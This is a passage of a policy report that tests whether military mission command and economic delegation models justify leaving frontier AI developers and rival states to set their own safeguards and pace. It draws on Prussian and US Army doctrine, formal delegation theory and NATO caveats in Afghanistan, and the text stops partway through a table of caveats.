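# Mission Command Among Rivals: Whether AI Labs and States Meet the Conditions for Delegating by Intent

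## What mission command is and what it requires

In mission command, the commander sets the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. A general tells a colonel that the army needs a river crossing by nightfall, and why. The colonel decides how to get it, and if the enemy has blown the bridge, he looks for a ford without asking first. Armies adopted the idea because the officer on the spot usually has local knowledge that headquarters lacks, and because waiting for orders takes time. Several Western armies now teach versions of it that descend from nineteenth-century Prussia.

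This reasoning is appealing for artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, know more about their own systems than any ministry does. A government might therefore state the purpose, such as preventing a catastrophe, and let each company choose its safeguards. But an army delegates to people who are supposed to be fighting on the same side, whereas developers compete with one another for customers and money, and states compete for power. Both face race incentives, which are rewards for being ahead of a rival that push an actor to move faster or take more risk than all would choose together. Whether delegation can work under those incentives depends on what it requires, which military doctrine sets out fairly explicitly.

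The main official statement of mission command is the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). On 30 June 2026, the Army closed the centre that prepared the manual, but *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026) reports only that the centre's staff and responsibilities moved to a larger headquarters, and no replacement for the manual seems to have followed.

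The Army manual defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The last four words will matter later in this report. Commanders put the approach into practice through the commander's intent and mission orders. The commander's intent states an operation's purpose and desired end state, guides subordinates when plans fail, and sets the limits within which they may improvise. Commanders write it themselves, in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Mission orders focus on the result and leave out the method, but they still assign tasks, resources and times, and include the minimum coordination the operation needs.

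Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864, which the Army reprints as a model, shows both. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach. He declined to supply a plan of campaign and told Sherman he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". He also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, which gave him a way to check that Sherman had understood. Sherman answered within days that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign served the others.

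### From Jena to the regulations of 1888

The conventional history begins with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (the Army's manual gives the date as 1809). Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau then rebuilt the Prussian army, Helmuth von Moltke developed their ideas as chief of the general staff from 1857, and the German regulations of 1888 made the result official. Small Wars Journal has published the same account. The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

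Moltke's argument rested on the uncertainty of war. Because he believed that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, he expected detailed instructions to be out of date as soon as fighting started. A commander who keeps intervening also takes over other people's work and cannot do all of it. *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* (Sonnenberger, 2014) describes how the British and French governments had used the telegraph to micromanage their armies in the Crimea, and how Moltke warned that it would sap the initiative of commanders at the front.

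In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel draws on German research to date the idea to 1858, when the Prussian regent ordered superiors not to interfere prematurely. He regards Scharnhorst's earlier reforms as only an intellectual starting point. Opponents known as "normal-tacticians" resisted the idea for decades. They feared that if every junior officer made his own decisions, the army could no longer mass its fire in an attack, and they wanted standard procedures that bound everyone. The 1888 regulations rejected their position, but the argument continued until the army had absorbed the lessons of the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars and restated the principle in its 1906 regulations. On this account, one army with a single king and a single system of officer schools needed nearly fifty years to settle on a doctrine of delegation.

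### The seven principles

The U.S. Army names seven principles that make mission command work: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can write the intent and mission orders in an afternoon, but the other five principles take longer to establish.

Competence comes first because the rest depends on it. Commanders continually assess how well their subordinates can do the job to decide how much to delegate. Mutual trust is shared confidence that superiors, subordinates and peers are competent and will do what they say. It grows mainly from shared experience, and the Army recognizes few shortcuts. As a partial exception, it allows that officers who have never met can extend each other basic trust, until events prove it wrong, if they have learned the same doctrine and professional language. Shared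 understanding means a common picture of the situation, the purpose and the problems in the way, but it does not require everyone to reach the same solution. It starts with doctrine and schooling and decays unless people keep talking.

Disciplined initiative means that a subordinate follows the plan until it no longer fits, then acts to achieve the commander's intent and reports as soon as possible. The Army treats this as a duty, so an officer who cannot reach headquarters while an opportunity is slipping away should act. The officer first considers whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. Commanders, in turn, accept risk. They support subordinates who make honest mistakes, especially in training, where mistakes do less harm, but they avoid gambles, which the Army defines as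 risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. Mission command assumes that the organisation can survive the errors made under it.

### When the doctrine calls for tighter control

Nothing in this amounts to a general case against central control. How much to delegate is itself a decision for the commander, who revises it as the situation changes, and the U.S. Army lists what should go into it. Besides the basic facts of the mission (the enemy, the terrain, the troops, the time available and so on) the list has ten entries:

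- the enemy's disposition and capabilities
- the synchronization and integration required
- constraints from higher headquarters
- risk
- legal and ethical ambiguity
- rules of engagement
- unit cohesion
- training
- trust
- shared understanding

Commanders need tight control when many units must act together within a short time. The Army's examples include air assaults and crossing a water obstacle in combat. In a pursuit, commanders who focus too much on synchronization miss opportunities. The control needed can also change within a single operation, since an air assault requires exact timing for the flight and landing but not for the ground fighting that follows.

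*Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2025) infers from the same manual that where trust and shared understanding are missing, commanders find it hard to grant discretion and their orders drift towards micromanagement. The doctrine therefore prescribes centralization for a force whose units are badly trained or do not trust each other, and for any task in which a unit that moves early endangers its neighbours. Anyone who cites mission command as a reason to leave AI developers alone has to show first that none of these circumstances applies to them.

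### What the hierarchy supplies

Incentives are not among the seven principles. The Army has little need to list them, because the chain of command manages them every day.

Economists who study delegation use the term "bias" for the distance between the decision an agent prefers and the one the principal would want with the same information. Armies reduce bias first through selection and promotion. Commanders study their subordinates, put them in situations where they must decide and live with the result, and pick out those fit for higher posts, partly by judging whether they are willing and able to lead by mission command. Armies also rely on discipline, since the law gives commanders the authority to enforce orders, and on removal. A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for what the subordinate does. An officer who fails while honestly serving the commander's intent can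 expect protection, but one who pursues his own ends puts his career at risk.

The German invasion of France in 1940, which the U.S. Army uses as a case study, shows how mission command works in practice. Moving armoured columns through the narrow roads of the Ardennes depended on strict march tables. Some subordinate commanders found their assigned routes too confining and ignored march discipline, which risked disrupting the whole movement. On the second day General Ewald von Kleist blamed the trouble on independent decisions at lower levels and threatened offenders with death. Once the troops reached the river Meuse, the same command wanted initiative from everybody. Heinz Guderian, a corps commander, had disobeyed or ignored several of Kleist's directives and won a great deal of ground. He offered his resignation in a quarrel over a short halt, and to his surprise Kleist accepted it.

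Moltke had adjusted how much freedom he gave his commanders in the same way seventy years earlier. In 1870 Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, commanding the Prussian First Army, attacked at Spicheren by the direct route, blocked the roads reserved for the Second Army and spoiled a planned encirclement. Moltke then replaced general directives with direct orders and ensured that only royal command could change the roads assigned to each army. In Sonnenberger's account, the Third Army kept its freedom throughout, and the others regained theirs once they no longer needed to coordinate closely.

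Even so, armies align their officers' incentives imperfectly. Stahel reports the historian Marco Sigg's finding that senior German commanders persistently went beyond their orders out of ambition, rivalry and resentment of higher authority. In his own work on the tank generals of the Second World War, Stahel found that they fought each other for scarce resources, attacked rivals in their reports and competed for promotions and medals. Promotion rewards loyalty to the common purpose, but it also gives officers a reason to compete with each other. If generals in one army do this in wartime, separate companies can hardly count on a shared goal to restrain their rivalry.

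### Kluck and Bülow at the Marne

The seven principles deal mostly with vertical trust, between a commander and his subordinates. The U.S. Army also asks for lateral trust, between neighbouring units. When a commander acts on his own initiative, the units on either side must trust him enough to adjust their movements to his without detailed instructions from above. Rivals with no common superior have only lateral trust, and the German offensive of 1914 shows how it can fail even among colleagues.

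The German plan sent three armies of the right wing sweeping through Belgium and northern France. Alexander von Kluck commanded the First Army and Karl von Bülow the Second. The German army had an established doctrine of delegation and prized initiative. In the wars of 1866 and 1870, that doctrine had required little communication between commanders, because the unit that met the enemy held him in front while its neighbours marched to the sound of the guns and struck his flanks. The 1914 plan, however, had a tight timetable and required the armies to advance as a coherent front, so each commander had to know what the others were doing. Sonnenberger finds no sign that anyone discussed what this change meant for the balance between initiative and coordination.

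The 1910 edition of the guidance for higher commanders made matters worse by giving the army commanders themselves the job of keeping the armies' efforts unified. It also relieved fighting units of responsibility for keeping information flowing, so headquarters and neighbouring units had to send liaison officers if they wanted news. Sonnenberger concludes that in practice commanders saw little importance in telling the supreme command or each other about their situation and intentions.

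On the evening of 8 September Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an emissary from the supreme command, was at Bülow's headquarters. The French were threatening the right flank of Kluck's First Army, and a gap had opened between it and Bülow's Second Army. While they talked, a report came in that French troops had broken through part of Bülow's line. Bülow at once ordered three corps to fall back fifteen to twenty kilometres, without consulting Kluck. Sonnenberger, following the historian Holger Herwig, treats this as the decision that ended the German offensive. Kluck says much the same in his memoirs, though he had good reason to blame Bülow.

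Bülow's order made sense from his position. He faced an envelopment and acted quickly on what he knew, much as the doctrine taught. But he could not judge from his headquarters how the order would affect Kluck, and nothing obliged him to find out.

The episode is an imperfect test of lateral trust because communications were slow and overloaded, and the supreme commander, Moltke's nephew of the same name, had largely lost control of the battle. Sonnenberger also blames an unclear operational approach and the lack of a working command structure. A stronger centre might have repaired the breach between the two armies, as the elder Moltke had done with Steinmetz. But that supports the narrower lesson that when one actor's safety depends on when another moves, shared training is a poor substitute for an obligation to inform each other or for an authority above them both.

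Military writers have begun to take seriously the problem of lateral cooperation. Kikuchi observes that theorists developed mission command around the relation between commander and subordinate, and suggests that networked air and naval forces may need to extend it to independent cooperation among units that have lost contact with headquarters. Those units would still share a higher commander's intent. The U.S. Army also works with partners outside the chain of command, among whom it counts private companies. The manual recommends building trust with them through cooperation and coordination, but offers no means of enforcing this. Allied states have tried to fill that gap with a common doctrine, as NATO did in Afghanistan.

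### Preaching and practice

Critics have long complained that armies praise mission command more than they practise it. In April 2019 General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers wrote that garrison bureaucracy was often at odds with the Army's doctrine, in a passage later quoted by War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal. Officers who need permission for everything in peacetime get little practice in deciding for themselves. A writer on The Forge, an Australian defence education site, argues that few Australians practise the German method, because the Australian version gives subordinates no leeway to vary or ignore an order.

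The German army, where mission command originated, may not have practised it consistently either. Stahel rejects the idea of a golden age. Sigg's study of three divisions in the Second World War found that independent action at the lower levels was the exception, and a 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Senior officers had radios and tended to lead from the front, so they could supervise closely enough that subordinates had little need to act alone. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive in the east, so the finding may not hold for the campaigns that made the method famous. But it does suggest that there is less reason to delegate when the centre can see more of what is happening, which would also apply to a regulator with good access to a company's systems.

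A writer on the First World War makes a harsher charge in Task & Purpose. He describes a German army that believed it practised mission command while its leaders routinely second-guessed their subordinates, and he says the pretence itself caused friction and corroded trust. A published doctrine therefore does not prove that an organisation practises mission command. The evidence has to come from how its members behave when following the doctrine is against their interests.

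### The four conditions as a test

Mission command therefore has four conditions. The first, mutual trust, comes directly from the manual. The second is shared doctrine, a common set of concepts, standards and procedures that lets actors predict one another's decisions. It is the part of "shared understanding" that can exist before a crisis begins. The third, common training, covers both competence and the repeated joint experience that builds trust. The fourth is aligned incentives, which an army's hierarchy provides implicitly and rivals must secure some other way.

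Each condition needs evidence that an outsider could observe. The table lists what would show that each condition is met, among developers and among governments.

| Condition | Frontier developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | A company holds back on the strength of a rival's promise, and later checks confirm that the rival kept it. Companies tell each other about their own failures before outsiders discover them. | A government relaxes a precaution because it believes another's report. Each gives warning of accidents it could have hidden. |
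| Shared doctrine | Two companies that get the same result on the same test apply equivalent safeguards, and each could have predicted the other's choice. | Officials on both sides use one definition of a dangerous incident and one threshold for raising the alarm. |
| Common training | Safety staff from different companies rehearse emergencies together, repeatedly, and change their procedures afterwards. | The governments run joint drills and test their crisis channels in quiet times, with the officials who would have to use them. |
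| Aligned incentives | A company that slows down for safety does not lose its market to one that carries on. Some outside body can punish a breach and has done so. | Each government would lose more by breaking the arrangement than it would gain, and the arrangement has survived a crisis or a change of leader. |

Some common kinds of evidence fall short of these standards. Engineers who move between companies bring a common professional language, which by the Army's reasoning supports a basic level of trust, but this does not amount to having trained together. A joint statement of principles resembles a commander's intent, but no commander issued it. A promise kept when it required no sacrifice is weak evidence of what will happen when a rival pulls ahead.

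A government's relation to the companies under its laws is different because it is vertical. A state can license a developer, fine it, or forbid it to operate, powers that roughly correspond to selection, discipline and removal. It can also state an intent that binds every company at once. It is harder for the state to know enough to judge how well the companies serve that intent.

The doctrine treats control as a matter of degree, so meeting one condition poorly does not rule out all delegation. A commander who doubts a subordinate can grant him less freedom, as Moltke did with Steinmetz, and let him decide within a limit. But someone must have the authority to set that limit. Rival companies have no such authority above them unless a government intervenes. Rival governments would have to create one by agreement, which would itself require some trust, and they have little.

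## When local knowledge justifies delegation

Economists also apply the argument from local knowledge to companies and whole economies, and they have examined how much it proves more carefully than the generals have. In their models, how much freedom a subordinate should have depends on how much more he knows than his superior and how biased he is.

### Hayek and the price of tin

The best-known economic argument for trusting people with local knowledge began as an attack on central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that no planner could ever assemble all the facts he would need. Many of those facts concern particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a stock of surplus goods. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts go stale quickly. They are also lost in the statistics a planner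 receives, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision. Hayek concluded that the planner has to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Moltke would have agreed with most of this, including Hayek's remark that planning would be much easier if plans could stand for long periods. They differ on how the man on the spot should account for what he cannot see. In an army he relies on the commander's intent, whereas in Hayek's economy he relies on prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, users economize or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order, though hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce.

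The people in Hayek's economy have no common purpose, and they need not trust one another, share a doctrine or have trained together. Of the four conditions, the economy needs only aligned incentives, which the price provides by making it expensive to use what others need more. This arrangement seems to suit rival companies better than mission command does, but it relies entirely on the price to align their incentives.

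When a company's decision harms people who have no dealings with it, the person deciding faces no price for that harm. Hayek's essay does not deal with such cases. A frontier developer that releases a model before its safeguards are ready collects the revenue from being early, while strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. The developer can learn a good deal about how to build models cheaply from the prices it pays for computing power and engineers, but almost nothing about that risk. Liability law or compulsory insurance could create something like the missing price, but neither would charge the company in full for the worst outcomes, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

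Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. Some of what a developer knows is scientific, such as general findings about how training changes a model's behaviour, and a well-staffed public institute could learn it. The rest is closer to the shipper's knowledge. An engineer knows which filter slows down under heavy traffic, or which internal tool gives a model more access than anyone intended, and no report to a ministry would convey all of that in time to be useful.

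He had little enthusiasm for the compromise in which the state hands planning to organized industries. He called it monopoly and said that few people like it when they see it. A plan to let AI developers set the pace of their industry among themselves would come close to this arrangement.

### What bias costs

Most economists who study delegation start from a model that Bengt Holmström published in 1984. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, restate it in its simplest form. A principal and an agent both care about one decision, which is a number. The principal wants it to equal θ, and the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. Only the agent can observe θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the number he wanted, so doubling the distance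 quadruples the loss. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently.

Suppose the principal is a government and the agent is a developer. The number is the speed at which the developer brings a new model to market, from 0 for the longest delay anyone would consider to 1 for immediate release. The model's actual safety would justify a speed of θ, and the developer wants to go faster than that by b.

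Under full delegation, the developer always chooses θ + b, so the government's loss is b². Under a central rule, the government knows only the range of θ, so it picks the midpoint, ½. Its average loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12 (about 0.083), whatever the developer's bias.

Capped delegation lets the developer choose any speed up to a limit, and the best limit is 1 − b. As long as θ is below 1 − 2b, the developer takes the speed it wants and the error is b. Above that point it takes the limit, and the error runs evenly from b too fast to b too slow as θ rises. Adding the two parts gives the average loss:

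b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

The formula holds for biases up to ½.

| Bias b | Loss, full delegation | Loss, central rule | Best limit | Loss, capped delegation | Cases in which the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 80% |
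| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.2, the developer never makes the decision the government would want, but giving it complete freedom produces less than half the expected loss of the central rule. At 0.4, complete freedom produces nearly twice the loss. The two are equal at a bias of about 0.29, which is the standard deviation of θ. With squared losses and a constant bias, the same comparison holds for other distributions: a principal choosing between full delegation and a fixed rule should delegate when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the right decision, given what the principal knows. A government that knows little about the right decision could therefore be justified in giving a developer complete freedom when a better-informed government would not be.

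### How a cap keeps some local knowledge

Capped delegation beats the central rule even at a bias of 0.4, where full delegation does badly. A developer biased towards speed has no reason to go too slowly, so the government gains nothing by forbidding low speeds. Below the cap, the government lets the developer use its knowledge and accepts the bias. When θ is between 1 − 2b and 1, the developer would ask for more than the cap, so the government sets a single speed for all these cases. The best choice is the midpoint of that range, 1 − b.

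Take a bias of 0.2 again, with a limit of 0.8. If θ is 0.7, the developer wants 0.9 but is held to 0.8, which halves the error. If θ is 0.95, the limit keeps the developer below the 0.95 that the government would prefer. The limit sometimes slows down a developer that should have been allowed to go faster, and the government accepts this because it cannot tell the two cases apart.

As the bias grows, the decision uses less of the developer's local knowledge. At a bias of 0.4, the limit binds in four cases out of five, and the loss is only a tenth lower than under the central rule. From 0.5 upwards, the government can do no better than fix the speed itself, and the developer's knowledge of the right speed goes unused.

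The government also has to estimate the bias. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.2 and sets the limit at 0.8, but the bias is really 0.4. The loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if it had ignored the developer. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets a limit of 0.6 for a developer whose bias is only 0.2, the loss is 0.040, the same as with no limit. The model also treats going too fast and going too slow as equally bad. If going too fast could do irreversible harm, the best limit would be lower than 1 − b.

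Anesi and Seidmann's own results cover cases where only a few situations can arise, and they are more encouraging for the principal. Suppose θ can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the bias is 0.2. A principal who allows only those three decisions gets the right one every time. When θ is 0, the agent would like 0.2, but 0 is closer to that than ½ is, so he picks 0. The same reasoning holds at the other two points. Without intermediate options, the agent can't make the small exaggerations he otherwise would. They give the real-life example of a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise when the evidence for that charge is missing. A short list of safeguard levels might discipline a developer in the same way, provided that the levels are far apart compared with its bias and that there are no more real situations than levels.

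### Asking for advice, or keeping a veto

A government could also keep the decision and ask the developer what it knows. The developer would then have reason to exaggerate, and the government would discount what it hears. In the standard model of "cheap talk", which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a developer with a bias of 0.2 can credibly convey only whether θ is below or above 0.1. The government then chooses 0.05 or 0.55, and its average loss is 0.061, which is lower than under the central rule but higher than the 0.040 under full delegation. At a bias of 0.4, the developer can credibly convey nothing.

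Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved the general result that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to his uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the finding about vetoes with a model in which the threat of refusal deters the agent from proposing poor projects that he would otherwise carry out. The veto then beats delegation if such projects are likely enough. This exception matters for AI because a government that required a licence for each new model would be relying on that kind of deterrence.

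People in laboratories follow the theory only roughly. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 participants in Amsterdam play managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests clashed. When managers had to delegate and the probability of a clash was 25 per cent, they left all three projects open in 66 per cent of their decisions. This fell to 14 per cent when the probability was 40 per cent, and to 13 per cent when it was 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, a manager concerned only with the expected payoff should have allowed a single project, but managers did so only 42 per cent of the time.

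Managers often chose to keep the decision and listen to the worker rather than delegate. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed, so advice was worth more than the simplest predictions implied. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also point out that Dessein's result can fail when the conflict comes and goes depending on circumstances that only the agent can see, as it did in their experiment. This kind of conflict may describe an AI developer better than a constant bias does, because its safety team can be candid for months and then become less so when a test result threatens a launch date.

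### Agents who depend on each other

All this concerns one agent at a time, but developers affect each other, much as Kluck and Bülow did at the Marne. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies the corresponding problem inside a company. Two division managers each know their own local conditions and want a decision that suits them without straying too far from what the other division does. A headquarters that cares about total profit could decide for both, but it knows neither set of conditions and depends on reports that the managers have reason to slant.

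Alonso and colleagues find that divisions can make better decisions than headquarters even when coordination is very important, because the need to coordinate changes what people are willing to tell each other. As coordination becomes more important, managers who decide for themselves listen more carefully, while managers who report to headquarters exaggerate more because they expect it to impose a compromise. Headquarters therefore does better only when coordination is important and the managers are also strongly biased towards their own divisions. The measure of that bias runs from ½, for a manager who cares equally about both divisions, to 1, for one who cares only about his own. Below 17/28, or about 0.61, leaving the decisions to the divisions is always better.

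The difference in losses between delegating and centralizing can be small. Suppose local fit and coordination have equal weight and total uncertainty is 1. If managers are completely selfish, the formulas give a loss of 0.50 when the managers decide and 0.46 when headquarters decides. At a bias of 0.6, the losses are 0.420 and 0.421, respectively. Even a perfectly informed headquarters would lose 0.40, because the two divisions' decisions cannot both fit local conditions and match each other.

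Alonso and colleagues' main real-world example is General Motors in the 1920s. Its president, Alfred Sloan, left the division managers in control and in 1923 set up a General Technical Committee where their engineers could exchange ideas. The committee mostly shared information, and it seems to have worked. But rival developers don't have a common owner, as the General Motors divisions did, and a company that gains when its competitor stumbles is more biased than any manager on the scale Alonso and colleagues use. The managers in their model also lose when their decisions diverge, whereas a company in a race wants to be a little ahead.

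The model still helps to distinguish decisions that can be delegated from those that need coordination. It favors decentralization when the need to coordinate is small enough, however selfish the managers are. How a developer filters its own AI's answers needs little coordination because it hardly affects whether a competitor's filter works. The pace of development needs more, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers and achieve little for safety.

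### The evidence on trust in firms

If trust makes delegation possible, firms in places where people trust each other should delegate more. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tested this with survey data on almost 4,000 firms in twelve countries in Europe, North America and Asia. The firms were medium-sized manufacturers, according to NBER's *International Differences in Decentralization and Productivity*. The survey measured how much say plant managers had, relative to central headquarters, over investment, hiring, production and sales.

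In one model of delegation, a chief executive is short of time, so plant managers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rare ones up to her. If she does not trust the managers, because they might take bribes from an equipment seller, for instance, she keeps more decisions for herself and can run fewer plants. If she has to deal with one problem in ten instead of one in five, she can run twice as many. The model predicts that trust leads to more delegation and larger firms.

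Bloom and colleagues found that firms with headquarters in high-trust regions gave plant managers significantly more authority, even after allowing for differences between countries. Firms in the United States and northern Europe delegated most, and those in southern Europe and Asia least. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that trust accounted for about half of the variation in decentralization, but the published abstract omits this figure.

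Many other things that trusting regions have in common could explain this correlation, so the researchers looked inside multinational companies. In California, a subsidiary of a company from high-trust Sweden would typically leave more to its local managers than a subsidiary of a French company would. The difference depended on how much people in the home country trusted people in the host country. The pattern held even where all the managers came from the host country. It also held when the researchers used religious similarity between the two countries to isolate the part of trust that the firm could not have caused, though this result is only suggestive because religious similarity may affect how firms organize themselves through something other than trust.

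The study is good evidence that trust matters for delegation within a hierarchy, but weaker evidence about rivals. The chief executive and a plant manager work for the same company, and the chief executive can dismiss the manager, so trust in these firms adds to incentives that are already fairly similar. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that strong incentives or strict monitoring could make managers behave well. This is more promising for AI, because a government can inspect a developer without trusting it.

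### Method, pace and public risk

For AI, local knowledge and bias point to different treatment for different decisions.

A developer knows a great deal about which safeguards suit its own model, and that knowledge changes from week to week. Its bias in choosing them is fairly small, since a safeguard that fails embarrasses the company and may get it sued. It will still prefer cheap safeguards, and filters that annoy few paying customers. Its bias about how fast to proceed is much larger, because being early is profitable and the risk falls mostly on others. The formal models discussed later address how race incentives produce this bias. A developer knows no more than anyone else about how much risk the public should accept. It may have the best estimate of how likely a disaster is, but it has no special insight into what people outside the company will tolerate.

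| Decision | What the developer knows and the government does not | Developer's bias | What the theory recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard to use | A great deal, and it changes quickly | Small | Leave it to the developer and ask for results |
| Whether a model is dangerous enough to need one | Most of the test results | Moderate, and large near a launch | Let the developer test against levels it did not set, with outside checks |
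| How fast to train and release | How ready its own safeguards are | Large | Capped delegation |
| How much risk the public should accept | Little | Large | Decide it outside the company |

Regulators can prescribe a technology, or they can prescribe a result and measure it. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined a third option, which is to require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. Drawing on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they concluded that this approach can work well when firms differ a good deal from one another and regulators find the results hard to monitor. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers' systems and customers differ and nobody can measure a failure to prevent a catastrophe until the catastrophe has happened.

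Coglianese and Lazer did not present management-based regulation as a light form of regulation, because it draws regulators into several stages of a firm's work and people disagree about what good management is. The regulator also has to set the goal. If a company writes its own plan and also chooses the level of risk the plan must meet, the regulator has fully delegated a decision on which the company is heavily biased.

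The best case for giving developers wide discretion starts with how little governments know. At a bias of 0.1, central rule in Holmström's model produces eight times the loss of complete freedom, and a ministry that cannot guess what next year's models will do is in roughly the position the model assumes. The model also assumes that the government wants the right thing. A real government may want a national champion to win, and if its bias is larger than the company's, taking control makes matters worse. Rules go out of date, and a mistaken rule that binds every developer fails everywhere at once. Control may also reduce how much developers learn. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention research on workers who must make an effort to learn anything, and who have less reason to do so when a manager keeps authority. A developer that expects a ministry to overrule it might study its models less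 closely.

These arguments seem right about method, and they are strong enough that a government should need a specific reason before it dictates a particular safeguard. They are a much weaker case for letting companies set their own pace. A cap on speed still lets a company go as slowly as its engineers think wise and use any method it likes. Letting companies try different speeds teaches useful lessons only if everyone survives the failures. The argument from the government's ignorance is harder to answer, because a badly informed government can easily put the limit in the wrong place. But it could correct some of its ignorance by testing models itself, whereas better information would not change what a developer gains from being first.

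## NATO in Afghanistan: allied states with a shared doctrine

Within a company or a country, someone already has the authority to delegate. Governments that act together must first give some of their own authority to a common commander, and each can take its share back. The war in Afghanistan is a favourable test of how much authority governments will give in this way, because most of those that did so were old allies.

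The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) began at the end of 2001 as a small force for Kabul under a United Nations mandate. NATO commanded it from August 2003 to December 2014 and expanded it across the country in stages. NATO (2013) put ISAF's strength at 99,590 troops in April of that year, 68,000 of them American. The core members had a defence treaty, common standards, decades of joint exercises and a single named commander, a starting position that few groups of governments will ever improve on.

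Most of what outsiders know about how the contingents worked together comes from two political scientists, Saideman and Auerswald. Their *Comparing Caveats* (2012) examines three countries closely. Their book *NATO in Afghanistan*, which opens with the chapter *NATO at War* (2014), extends the study to eight.

### A common doctrine with national reservations

NATO defines mission command as "a philosophy of command that advocates centralised, clear intent with ..." (quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*). During the ISAF years, it was only one part of the alliance's approach to command. According to *Multinational Mission Command* (Sjøgren and Nilsson, 2025), NATO made it the overarching philosophy in 2022.

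Under NATO's standardization agreements, each signatory commits to adopting a shared standard for anything from ammunition to the layout of an order. NATO doctrine has three levels. *AJP-01*, at the top, describes how officers should think about operations. Below it, other joint manuals cover particular functions such as land warfare, and the tactical manuals at the bottom are more prescriptive.

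Governments can accept NATO doctrine with exceptions. *AJP-3*, NATO's manual on conducting operations, includes a page of national reservations, with a warning that the list may be incomplete. The British edition of *AJP-01* keeps the NATO text unchanged but adds British passages, which take precedence where terms and processes differ.

René Ochs, of the German armed forces, found in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units* that NATO members understand and apply mission command differently, and that this affects how willing superiors are to hand over responsibility. Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and concluded that the alliance's commanders lack some of the means national armies use to embed the doctrine. Even so, shared standards helped medical teams from several countries work together in Afghanistan, where one nation's aircraft also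 regularly supported another's infantry.

### Two chains of command

Every contingent in ISAF answered to two chains of command. In NATO's chain, the member governments agreed on a mission by consensus and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe directed it. Below him were a joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands, the ISAF commander in Kabul and the regional commands. The other chain ran from the contingent's senior national officer directly to his own capital. That officer could refuse an alliance order on his country's behalf, a power soldiers call the red card.

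*NATO at War* describes this as a hybrid principal-agent relationship, in which one agent serves two kinds of principal. The officer's national capital chose him, wrote his instructions, decided how closely to watch him, and could promote or dismiss him. NATO, the other principal, could do none of these things for a national contingent.

Rick Hillier, a Canadian general, faced this problem when he commanded ISAF in 2004. A Canadian colonel controlled the Canadian troops in Kabul under strict instructions from home, and Hillier had to telephone Ottawa to override him. Hillier called his countrymen the "CAN'T BATs", after CANBAT, NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion, and frequently used other nations' soldiers instead.

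### What governments forbade

A national caveat is a government's restriction on how an alliance commander may use its troops. It is a form of capped delegation, but the government sets the cap and the alliance commander must work within it. The examples below come mostly from Saideman and Auerswald's work.

| Kind of caveat | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Germany largely confined its troops to the north | German mentors stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they trained went to fight elsewhere |
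| Night operations | Most German troops stayed in their bases at night | Commanders had fewer troops for patrols after dark |
| Type of mission | Until 2009 Germany allowed lethal force only against an attack that was under way or imminent | German units could not go looking for Taliban leaders or bomb factories |
| Calls home | Until 2005 Canadian officers needed approval for riskier operations | An answer could take a day or more |

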